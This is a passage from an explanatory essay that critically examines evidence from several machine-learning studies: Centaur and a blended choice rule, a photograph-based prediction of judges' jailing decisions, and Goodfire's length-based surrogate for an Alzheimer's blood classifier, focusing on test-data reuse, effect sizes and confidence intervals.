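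### Which data tested which model

Binz and colleagues took the participants for this comparison from Centaur's test set, so Centaur had not trained on them. But the researchers revised the blended rule's formula after inspecting these participants' choices, then used the same choices to fit β and σ for each person and calculate the AIC. The AIC corrects for the fitted parameters, but not for revising the formula to suit the data.

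The test was also very small. Nobody fitted Centaur to these people, so its AIC presumably includes no penalty, and its total log loss would be half of 72.5, or 36.3. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists Centaur's mean log loss on this task as 0.06 per choice. Dividing 36.3 by 0.06 gives about 600 choices, or about six people, which is consistent with holding out a tenth of fewer than 100 participants.

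With six people, the AIC can be split into its two parts.

| Model | AIC | Parameters per person | Penalty | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step rule | 181.7 | 1 | 12 | 84.9 |
| Blended rule | 71.7 | 2 | 24 | 23.9 |
| Centaur | 72.5 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 |

On this calculation, the blended rule fits the choices considerably better than Centaur, and the two tie only after the AIC's penalty is applied. The tie therefore depends on the penalty being about right, but the penalty is an approximation that works best with plenty of data and with parameters that are not at the edge of their range. These participants were very consistent (a log loss of 0.06 corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for the choice they made), so the best-fitting β may be extremely large for some of them. The difference of 0.8 between the two AICs means little, since it would disappear if the rule had given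 a single choice a probability of 30% instead of 45%.

The low losses guarantee fairly high fidelity. Each time a model gives the actual choice a probability below 50%, its total log loss grows by at least 0.69. The totals are 36.3 for Centaur and 23.9 for the blended rule, so Centaur was wrong on at most 52 choices and the rule on at most 34. The two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 86 of the 576 choices and agree on at least 85%. For the moral dilemmas, the equal accuracies guaranteed only 54% agreement.

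Psych-101 already contains the data for a better test. Binz and colleagues left out of this analysis the nine tenths of participants in the product experiment who were in Centaur's training set. Those participants' choices could be used to compare the rules fairly with each other, though not with Centaur, which was trained on them. To compare the blended rule with Centaur, the researchers could fit β and σ to the first 48 choices of each test participant and predict the other 48. Centaur similarly learns about a test participant only from earlier choices in the session.

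### An automated search finds a rival rule

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz and three colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to revise the rule. In each round, a program fitted the current rule to each person and listed the choices for which the rule's log loss was at least 0.05 higher than Centaur's. Qwen3-32B received this list and the rule's code, and wrote a new version. They ran this procedure ten times from each of the three original strategies, with five rounds per run.

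The final rules had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best reached 71.73. One of the best rules gives extra weight to the most valid expert. The researchers describe it as a way of moving between take the best and the weighted-additive strategy, and several of the other rules showed the same pattern. The rule they describe this way has practically the same score as the rule that was supposed to replace weighing, so the scores give no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

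The automated search also reuses the test data more heavily than the original study did. Each rule went through up to five revisions based on the same participants' choices, and 71.73 is the best result of 30 runs. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17. The researchers used Centaur's score as the ceiling when they said that the rules predict behaviour "at noise ceiling", but a rule with two fitted numbers per person had already beaten that score.

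### What Centaur relies on

Regret minimization assumes that when Centaur predicts a choice and the rule does not, the rule is missing something about how people choose. But Centaur might instead have learned an accidental regularity in the records. For example, if participants tended to alternate between two keys, Centaur could predict some choices without using the ratings, and a psychologist who looked for a reason in the products would not find one.

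In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from this dependence on earlier choices. In some of the four experiments they examined, Centaur beat the specialised models even when its input contained only the choices and no description of the task. In others, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

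Binz and colleagues had found something similar in two experiments, one on gambles and one on whether to take money now or later. When Centaur predicted each choice without the others as input, it only matched the specialised models, so its lead in those experiments came from using the earlier choices.

A person's earlier choices between products show whether that person tends to follow expert 1, which is what σ measures, so using those choices is not necessarily a shortcut. It is a shortcut here only if Centaur uses them in a way unrelated to the products, as with alternating keys.

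In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it outperformed the specialised models by the widest margins.

| Change to the input | Better than the specialised model | Better than the original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 of 4 tasks | 2 of 4 tasks |
| Instructions replaced by an order to always answer "J" | 4 of 4 tasks | 2 of 4 tasks |
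| Everything removed except the choices | 2 of 4 tasks | |

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions. But they also found that it predicted significantly better with the full text than with any altered version, so it makes some use of what they removed.

The order to answer "J" is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, not to obey. The rest of the text still showed participants pressing other keys, so a good predictor should soon discount the order. Removing the instructions is not decisive either, because the trial descriptions remain and often make the task clear.

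Centaur's success when given only the choices is stronger evidence, but the specialised models it was compared with predicted poorly on these tasks. According to the figures in Oh and Gobet, the specialised model for a task about planting trees had a log loss of 0.91, worse than the 0.69 from guessing at random between the two answers. In another task, the specialised model scored 1.04, slightly better than the 1.10 from guessing. Liu and Ding chose the tasks where Centaur had the largest leads, so they partly selected those with the worst specialised models.

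Centaur predicts held-out participants well, so "shortcut" describes the problem better than "overfitting", the term Liu and Ding use. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks do not refute the whole approach but are enough "to shift the burden of proof".

Oh and Gobet provide the most extensive reply. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing the text in stages. They measured the share of the improvement over guessing that survived:

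retention = (loss from guessing − loss with altered text) / (loss from guessing − loss with full text)

On average, the models retained 84% without the instructions. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw with vague phrases such as "a shape", retention fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices and a minimal list of possible answers, retention was −26%. Oh and Gobet conclude that choices alone are not enough in general, although they were enough in two of the tasks Xie and Zhu examined.

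They also report results for Centaur itself on the product task.

| Text given to Centaur | Log loss per choice | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.06 | 100% |
| No instructions | 0.08 | 97% |
| Ratings masked | 0.74 | −8% |
| Choices only | 0.74 | −8% |
| Guessing at random | 0.69 | 0% |

Centaur's success clearly depends on the ratings, so a habit such as alternating keys cannot explain it. The ten choices behind the blended rule are therefore fairly trustworthy, especially since the six in print show the same clear pattern in the ratings. However, the test does not show how Centaur combines the ratings, or how much it learns about each person from earlier choices. Researchers could investigate this by keeping the ratings for the current pair of products and deleting the earlier trials.

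The product task does not require a model of Centaur's size either. The original Llama had a log loss of 0.15 on it, lower than the specialised model's 0.19. After training on Psych-101, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 0.09. Oh and Gobet found that size mattered much more for experiments unlike those in the training data.

### When a predictor reacts less than people do

Tests that remove part of the input measure how the reference model depends on that part, not how people do. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows how much the two can differ, using simulated participants whose decision process is known exactly. The participants chose repeatedly among four options with changing payoffs. In one version, 10% of their choices were random and the rest depended only on past rewards.

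A Llama model that Xie trained in the same way as Centaur predicted these choices almost as well as possible, with a log loss of 0.39 compared with 0.36 for the true process. A second Llama model, which had no access to the rewards, reached 0.48, far better than the 1.39 from guessing. Earlier choices predict later ones well here because they result from earlier rewards. Centaur's success on choices alone therefore does not show that the participants were acting out of habit.

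Xie then kept each simulated participant's choices but swapped in another participant's rewards. This raised the log loss of the true process by 2.07 but that of the first Llama model by only 0.19. The simulated participants relied only on rewards, yet a psychologist judging by the Llama model's small increase would have concluded that rewards hardly mattered to them.

Masking can also overstate how much a model relies on the hidden information. With the ratings masked, Centaur did worse than random guessing, which means its predictions were overconfident. Its training texts always contained real ratings, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar wording rather than the missing information.

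### Prediction and psychological theory

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what this shows about the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the task with spaceships and magic carpets, but no training on it. These models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers argue that Centaur's good fit is therefore not evidence that its mechanism resembles a person's.

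Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) consider Psych-101 a valuable resource but titled their response *Centaur: A model without a theory*. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that Centaur rules almost nothing out. They argue that it could learn to reproduce data that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. If its predictions failed, nobody would know whether to blame the data, the training method or one of its 70 billion parameters.

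This objection applies much less to the blended rule, because the rule excludes many patterns of behaviour. For example, no value of σ lets a less valid expert count for more than a more valid one. The rule also makes predictions that could distinguish it from other ways of combining the two strategies. Suppose one person follows the best expert on a random 80% of choices and counts approvals on the rest, while another follows the blended rule with σ = 0.9 and β = 10.

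| Experts who prefer A | Experts who prefer B | Random switching: chance of choosing A | Blended rule: chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 80% | 78% |
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 80% | 29% |

The six printed choices are all in the first row, where the two people behave almost identically. A new experiment with many pairs like those in the second row could tell them apart. Pairs in which expert 2 disagrees with experts 3 and 4 would help distinguish the blend from nearly perfect weighing, because the statistically best weights slightly favour expert 2, while the blend with σ = 0.8 favours the other two.

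## Judges' jailing decisions: weak effects that a large sample makes significant

The rule for choosing between products predicted the choices of about six people as well as Centaur did. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) had nearly 10,000 test cases but a much weaker result. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, they trained a network to predict from a booking photograph whether a judge would jail the person, then paid members of the public to identify which facial features changed its prediction. The two features these people named are highly statistically significant, but they predict individual decisions only slightly better than chance.

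### Predicting the decision from a photograph

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan used data on about 51,000 arrests from 2017 to 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. About 23% of the defendants stayed in jail.

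They trained one model on the written record (charge, prior convictions, age and gender) and a neural network on the pixels of the photograph. The two models together had an AUC of 0.780, and the photograph network alone had 0.625, where 0.5 is chance.

The photograph alone achieves 45% of the combined model's improvement over chance (0.125/0.280). Its R², the share of variation explained, is 0.03, or 27% of the combined model's 0.11. These percentages do not measure how much accuracy the combined model would lose without the photograph, because the photograph and the record contain overlapping information. For example, a face usually reveals gender, which is also in the record.

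Gender alone explains 19.5% of the variation in the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan added age, race, skin tone, and ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked. They also paid participants to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, to cover anything else that people might already recognise. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time. All these factors together explain 22.3% of the variation.

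The other 78% is variation in the network's output that known facial features leave unexplained. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, describe it as predictive signal, but some of it could be error. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked this against the judges' decisions. Where the network's predictions differed by 10 percentage points, actual jailing rates differed by 7.0 points, and by 6.2 points after controlling for all the known factors. The second figure would be zero if the unexplained part were only error, and should be about 10 if it contained no error.

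### Altering faces until people can name the difference

Heat maps did little to show what the network relied on. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face and could not show how the face would have to change to look older. Comparing real photographs is also difficult, because any two faces differ in many ways unrelated to the prediction. The researchers therefore created pairs of artificial faces in four steps.

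1. They trained a generator, a network that produces realistic booking photographs. A second network tried to tell its images from real ones, and each improved by competing with the other.
2. Starting from an artificial face, they changed it gradually in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail, using only faces the generator could produce. In one example, the prediction went from 13% to 41%.
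3. They showed pairs of these faces to people outside the research team, who guessed which one had the higher prediction, learned the right answer, and finally described the differences they had noticed.
4. Other people rated real photographs for the feature that the first group had named most often.

The third step guards against researchers reading their own ideas into the images. To test the procedure, the team first altered faces to change their predicted age. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

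For jailing, 54 people each saw 50 pairs. They began close to chance and were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them named grooming, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". A separate group of 343 people then rated almost 33,000 photographs for grooming on a nine-point scale.

To find a second feature, the researchers retrained the predictor on pairs of jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that neither would help it much. They used this predictor to alter new faces and showed them to 52 more people. About 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face was. Judges had released well-groomed defendants and heavy-faced defendants more often than others.

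The procedure can find only features that the generator can draw and people can describe. It can also find shortcuts. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that if places differed in both their jailing rates and their photograph backgrounds, the altered images could show a change of background.

### How much the two features explain

A formula built from the named features is a surrogate for the network. The table shows how much of the variation in the network's predictions such formulas explain, which measures their fidelity. It also shows how much of the variation in the judges' actual decisions they explain.

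| Inputs to the formula | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and heavy face | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Known facial features, without the guesses | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| Known features, guesses, grooming and heavy face | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| The network's prediction | 100% | 3.3% |
| All of the above | | 3.9% |

The two new features explain another 5 percentage points of the variation in the network's predictions, more than all the known factors other than gender, but 73% remains unexplained. By comparison, the simple stress formulas for aftershocks each explained more than 98% of the variation in their network's forecast.

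In the published regressions, the two features, grooming and heavy face, account for only about a sixth of what the network adds to earlier knowledge about judges' decisions. Adding the network's prediction to the known factors raises the explained variation in those decisions by about 2.0 percentage points, or by 1.7 points if the formula already contains the two features. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that researchers could repeat the procedure to find more features, since their aim was to show that it works and not to explain the decisions fully.

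Heavy-facedness also contains information that the network's prediction lacks. Adding that prediction to the formula roughly halves the estimated effect of heavy-facedness on jailing, but the effect remains three standard errors from zero. The same addition almost eliminates the effect of grooming.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, prove a result that helps explain why naming weak features is hard. Their method looks for features of text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The candidate features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text using a few active units out of many. A statistical model selects the units that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes each one in words. Headlines that fit one such description, "mentions being surprised or shocked", tended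 to get more clicks.

Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts where a unit is active and texts where it is not. Suppose the description applies in at least a share q of the cases where the unit is active, and the unit is active in at least a share q of the cases where the description applies. The same difference calculated from the description is then at least

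S − (1 − q)/m

where m is the share of texts without the feature, by whichever of the two measures is smaller. If q is 95% and m is 90%, the loss is at most 0.056. A unit with S = 0.20 is then certain to give a description that separates the outcomes by at least 0.144. With S = 0.055, the description might predict nothing. This is a worst case, but it shows that a weak feature needs a much more accurate name than a strong one.

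### Significance and size

Whether a correlation is statistically significant depends on the size of the sample as well as on its strength. For a weak correlation r in a sample of N cases, the distance from zero in standard errors is approximately

r × √N

A correlation of r explains r² of the variance, whatever the sample size, so a correlation of 0.03 explains 0.09%. With 10,000 cases, that correlation is three standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about once in 370 samples.

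Grooming explains 0.21% of the variance in the judges' decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.046. The table shows how significant that correlation would be in samples of different sizes.

| Cases | Standard errors from zero | Probability of a result this large by chance | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 15% | 0.21% |
| 9,604 (the study) | 4.5 | Less than 0.001% | 0.21% |

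Heavy-facedness has a correlation of 0.065 with jailing decisions and explains 0.42% of their variance. In predicting individual decisions, grooming has an AUC of 0.531, heavy-facedness 0.544 and the two together 0.553. A lawyer who used them to predict whether a particular client would be jailed would do little better than guessing.

The same effects sound much larger when expressed as jailing rates. The rate differs by 5.5 percentage points between the worst-groomed and best-groomed quarters of defendants, and for heavy-facedness the difference is 7 points. Both descriptions are correct. Each defendant is either jailed or released, so individual outcomes vary widely around any average, and a difference of a few points in the average explains little of that variation.

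Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that both differences exceed the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. That comparison favours the facial features, because their differences are between the top and bottom quarters of a scale, whereas the arrest gap is between two groups that include all defendants. A change of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) has an effect of 2.0 points for grooming, 2.8 for heavy-facedness and about 2.3 for a violent charge. These effects are similar in size, which is still remarkable given that grooming is legally irrelevant.

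In a small sample, even larger estimated effects can fail to reach significance. The researchers asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society to guess the judges' decisions from 360 photographs. In these cases, the estimated effects of both features were larger than in the full data (partly because the researchers had chosen photographs so that half of the people had been jailed), but neither was significant at the 5% level. The staff's guesses predicted the decisions about as well as the network did, and the two together explained almost exactly the sum of what each explained alone. The staff and the network must have relied on largely different information.

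Papers on newer methods for generating hypotheses often measure success by statistical significance. Movva and colleagues report that 45 of their 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for competing methods. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports two to four times as many significant hypotheses as competing methods, after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold is 0.25%, and a correlation of 0.03 in 10,000 cases just misses it. With 20,000 cases, the same correlation passes easily. The correction reduces false discoveries due to chance, but in a large dataset trivial relationships can still pass and be counted as successes.

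### When a weak effect matters

A weak effect can matter if it applies to many people and the consequences are serious. Police in the United States make more than 10 million arrests a year, and a case typically takes two to four months to resolve. Time in jail can cost people their jobs and makes them more likely to plead guilty. Among 10,000 defendants, a difference of 5.5 points between the best-groomed and worst-groomed quarters is about 140 people. If grooming caused that difference, it would be a substantial injustice, even though grooming explains almost nothing about any single decision.

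The true correlation may also be somewhat stronger than the measured one. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14. Averaging about 11 ratings per photograph removes much of this noise, but not all. By a standard correction, perfectly measured grooming would correlate with jailing at about 0.058 and explain 0.33% of the variance.

But a confounder, a third factor related to both the feature and the outcome, can easily produce a weak correlation. If grooming had no effect, a confounder that correlates at 0.21 with both grooming and jailing would produce a correlation of 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.044, nearly the whole observed value. To produce a correlation of 0.5, both of the confounder's correlations would have to be about 0.71, and researchers would probably notice such a strong factor. A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the confounded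 correlation more precise.

One possible confounder comes from the way the study defines jailing. Ludwig and Mullainathan counted defendants as released if the judge let them go without payment or if they paid cash bail within three days of arrest. People whose bail was set but who could not raise the money therefore count as jailed. Suppose judges set bail for 40% of defendants, and the share who paid it rose by 5 points with each standard deviation of grooming. Jailing would then fall by 2 points per standard deviation, the entire observed effect, even if no judge took any notice of grooming. (Both numbers are invented, but neither is extreme.)

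The researchers controlled for several such factors. Both features still predicted the decisions after controls for arrests on drug charges and for other people's ratings of each defendant's mental health and socioeconomic status. Heavy-facedness also remained predictive after a control for having a baby face, which earlier studies had linked to legal judgments. But ratings from a photograph are a poor measure of wealth. If their correlation with actual wealth were 0.6, controlling for them would remove only about 36% (0.6²) of the confounding. The main regressions for the two features also leave out the charge and the prior record, both of which a judge would know.

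The controls that the researchers did include weaken one of the two findings. When the formula includes demographics, the psychological ratings, the human guesses and heavy-facedness, the effect of grooming falls from 2.0 to 1.0 percentage points per point on the rating scale, with a standard error of 0.5, which makes it only borderline significant. Controlling for competence may remove part of the real effect, though, since good grooming could be what makes a face look competent. The effect of heavy-facedness is the more secure finding because it hardly changes, from 2.3 to 2.2 points.

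*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) introduces controls earlier, during feature selection. It adapts the method of Movva and colleagues to select features by how well they predict the outcome after accounting for variables the researcher chooses. This avoids features that merely repeat those variables, but it cannot adjust for anything the researcher did not measure.

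### The sealed test set

Ludwig and Mullainathan divided their data by person, so that nobody appeared in more than one part. They trained the models on 22,696 cases and calculated the published results on another 9,604. They kept a further 19,009 cases in a "lock-box" that they did not touch until the journal had accepted the article.

They needed the lock-box because they had run many models while writing the article, so the 9,604 cases were no longer fully held out. When they repeated the main analyses on the lock-box data, a few coefficients changed but the core findings were similar, including those for the two facial features. The lock-box gave much stronger protection than there was in the study of product choices, where the researchers revised their rule on the same choices they used to score it.

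The sealed set included 4,759 cases from the last six months of the period, when only 15% of defendants stayed in jail, compared with 23% earlier. The findings therefore held beyond the exact conditions of the training data. But the sealed cases came from the same county, and release was defined the same way. If unpaid bail produced the correlation with grooming in the rest of the data, it would also produce that correlation in the sealed set.

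### What the study can say about judges

The study shows that, in this county, a defendant's appearance in a booking photograph was related to whether that person stayed in jail, and that earlier research on faces explained only part of the relationship. It does not show that judges reacted to the features people named, because judges also heard from police and lawyers and had information from arrest reports that was not in the data. For example, a defendant who looked dishevelled in the photograph might also have behaved erratically during the arrest.

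A judge might also treat appearance as a sign of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by comparing how strongly jailing depended on predicted rearrest risk and on the network's prediction from the face. For risk to explain the whole effect of the face, the probability of rearrest would have to rise by 1.14 for each one-unit rise in the network's prediction. Among released defendants, it rose by 0.61. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to bring the overall figure to 1.14. They tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors. Risk could still explain about half of the effect, although rearrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because the police may react to faces too.

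The best evidence that appearance has an effect comes from an experiment in which researchers randomly altered artificial faces to look better or worse groomed, or more or less heavy, and gave each one a random charge and criminal record. Online participants then chose which of two defendants they would jail. Because the researchers assigned appearance at random, it could not be related to wealth, behaviour or criminal history. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. The effect of grooming was equivalent to moving a defendant by 4 percentile points in predicted risk of rearrest, and the effect of heaviness to moving them by 6.

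This shows that the altered faces can influence people who have little else to go on. However, altering one feature may also have changed another aspect of the face, and the participants were not judges deciding real cases. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle the matter. They suggest changing how clearly judges can see defendants at video hearings, or improving some defendants' grooming before court.

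Such an experiment would also need to look at judges separately. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted a model to each judge's decisions. It found that small formulas based on court data generally captured those decisions, but that some judges treated similar defendants very differently. An average effect of 2 percentage points could mean that every judge reacts slightly to grooming, or that a fifth of them react by 10 points and the rest not at all.

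## Alzheimer's disease from blood samples: a promising small classifier tested on 25 people

With nearly 10,000 test cases, Ludwig and Mullainathan could detect effects that explain less than 1% of the variation in judges' decisions. Medical researchers who need blood from diagnosed patients often have so few test cases that even a large effect remains uncertain. An example is *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a January 2026 research post from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inside of AI models. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a large model that predicts from a blood sample whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. The analysis pointed to the length of DNA fragments in the blood, and a surrogate with 11 inputs based on fragment length did fairly well on 25 new people.

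Prima Mente developed Pleiades and is Goodfire's customer. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents the same work as a customer story. Both companies are describing their own methods and benefit commercially if the methods look successful. However, the research post gives a confidence interval for every test score and calls the work an early proof of concept.

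### DNA fragments in the blood

When cells die, some of their DNA enters the bloodstream in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it up. About 147 base pairs (the units of DNA length) wrap around each spool's core, and another protein protects about 20 more. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that this is why the most common fragment length in blood is about 167 base pairs. Tumour DNA tends to come in shorter fragments, and cancer researchers already use fragment length to look for early disease.

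Cell-free DNA also carries methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Their pattern differs between types of cell, so it gives clues about which type a fragment came from. Earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in methylation, and Goodfire expected Pleiades to rely mainly on those changes.

### From 7 billion parameters to 11 inputs

The study used a 7-billion-parameter version of Pleiades, which Prima Mente trained on 1.9 trillion symbols of human DNA data. Each symbol stands for one DNA letter or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's disease, the company added a classifier that combines Pleiades' output for single DNA fragments into a summary of each genome region, then combines those summaries into one prediction per person.

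Prima Mente trained this classifier on 81 people from an Oxford University study. About half had Alzheimer's disease, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The data contained more than 30 billion DNA fragments, which make each person's measurements very precise, but the sample size for learning how patients differ from healthy people is still 81.

Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which feeds the disease classifier. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. This shows only that the layer contains this information. Length is also easy to recover from a model that reads a fragment letter by letter, so the probes would need to do better than the same probes on an untrained model, as in the Collatz experiment.

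To find out what the classifier used, Goodfire split the same layer's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used on text. It then applied gradient attribution, which estimates how much a slight change in each feature would change the disease prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

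This is better evidence than the probes, because it connects the features to the prediction. But a feature that correlates with length may carry other information too. A longer fragment has more places for methyl groups, for example, so some of these features might partly reflect methylation.

The customer story mentions that Goodfire also disabled the main signals to look for weaker ones, but it gives no results. A direct test would be to select fragments so that everyone has the same mix of lengths in every region, then run Pleiades on those fragments. If its AUC fell to about 0.5, that would show Pleiades depends on length. If the AUC hardly changed, Pleiades would have enough other information to classify people without using length.

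Goodfire also plotted Pleiades' internal representation of fragments in three dimensions. Fragments of increasing length formed a U-shaped curve, with unusual curvature near the two nucleosome lengths, 147 and 167 base pairs. The post describes the curvature near 167 inconsistently, as a minimum in one place and a peak in another. Either way, the shape reveals little about Alzheimer's disease. Most fragments are about 167 base pairs long, so a model trained to reconstruct them would benefit from representing that length in detail.

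Goodfire used these findings and earlier cancer research to choose seven measures of fragment length, including the mean, the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. It calculated each one in 354 genome regions where methylation distinguishes four types of brain and immune cell, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate inputs.

Goodfire then replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's 354 regions. This removes distortions that affect all regions equally, but leaves others. For example, regions with mean lengths of 160, 165 and 170 base pairs have ranks 1, 2 and 3. A laboratory problem that adds 5 base pairs to all three does not change the ranks, but one that adds 8 to only the shortest does.

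To choose among the candidates, Goodfire repeated its selection procedure on 100 bootstrap samples. Each sample was drawn at random from the 81 people, 81 times with repeats allowed, so it contained about 51 different people on average. Eleven inputs passed the selection in at least 90 of the samples. The surrogate is a logistic regression with these 11 inputs, which came from all four cell types. Many measure the share of very short fragments.

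Bootstrapping helps to exclude inputs that look useful only because of one or two unusual people, but not chance patterns across the whole group, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 81 people. Even if none of the 2,478 candidate inputs were related to Alzheimer's disease, the best one would typically separate these patients from these controls with an AUC of about 0.7. The surrogate's strong performance on its training data is therefore not informative.

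Goodfire also notes that some of the useful regions lie near genes with a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's disease. However, Prima Mente had chosen the candidate regions for their relevance to the disease, so many of the rejected ones may lie near such genes too. Repeatedly drawing 11 of the 354 regions at random would show how often chance alone puts as many regions near these genes.

### The scores on 25 people

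The 25 people in the test group came from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. They differed from the training group in age and in how doctors diagnosed the disease, and researchers may have collected and sequenced their samples differently. These differences make this an out-of-distribution test, which is harder to pass than a test on held-out people from the original study.

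Goodfire compared the length surrogate with two models selected by the same procedure but based on other kinds of input. One used methylation. The other used estimates of how many fragments in a region came from the cell type associated with that region, since dying brain cells might release more DNA. Three more models combined different kinds of input.

| Inputs | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
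|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for length runs from slightly better than chance to nearly perfect. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's disease and 13 did not, there are 12 × 13 = 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUC of 0.78 means that the surrogate scored the patient higher in about 122 of them. Each patient belongs to 13 pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.08.

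A standard approximation gives the standard error of an AUC. For an AUC of A with m patients and n controls, it is

√( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn) )

With A = 0.78, m = 12 and n = 13, this is

√((0.172 + 0.340 + 0.902) / 156) = 0.095

The width of the published interval implies a similar standard error, about 0.10. The standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so halving it would take about four times as many, or 100. The interval would then run from about 0.69 to 0.87.

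A classifier that guessed at random would score at least this far from 0.5 in about 2% of tests of this size. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the surrogate can detect some difference between patients and controls, but poor evidence of how well it does so.

### Why the ranking is unsettled

Length scored higher than methylation and cell types, and Goodfire concludes that it generalizes better. But the intervals for length and methylation overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, so those two models could be equally good.

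Overlapping intervals do not prove that there is no difference, though. Both models scored the same people, so the difference between the scores can be more precise than either score alone, as in the paired comparison suggested for the Möbius network. Its standard error is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The widths of the published intervals give about 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation.

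| Correlation between the errors (ρ) | Standard error of the difference | Measured difference (0.23) in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 2.0 |

The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the correlation were about 0.5 or higher. That would require the two models to rank people within each group similarly. Goodfire argues that length and methylation provide complementary information, which suggests the correlation is lower.

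Goodfire could test this without new data by running a paired test. It would draw 25 people from the test group with repeats allowed, calculate the difference between the two AUCs, and repeat this thousands of times. If the middle 95% of the differences excluded zero, length would have done significantly better. If the result were still unclear, a new test with about 100 people would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.23, even with a correlation of zero.

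The evidence that the combined model improves on length alone is weaker still. The difference between 0.84 and 0.78 amounts to about 9 of the 156 pairs, and moving one patient in the ranking can change up to 13.

The low score for methylation also applies only to the models Goodfire built. Goodfire did not run the methylation classifiers from earlier studies on the 25 people, and the interval for its model extends to 0.79. Other researchers are still studying methylation in larger groups. *Native Methylation Sequencing for Detection and Monitoring of Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes using classifiers to assign DNA fragments from 219 blood samples to types of nerve and brain cell.

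### Six models and one small test group

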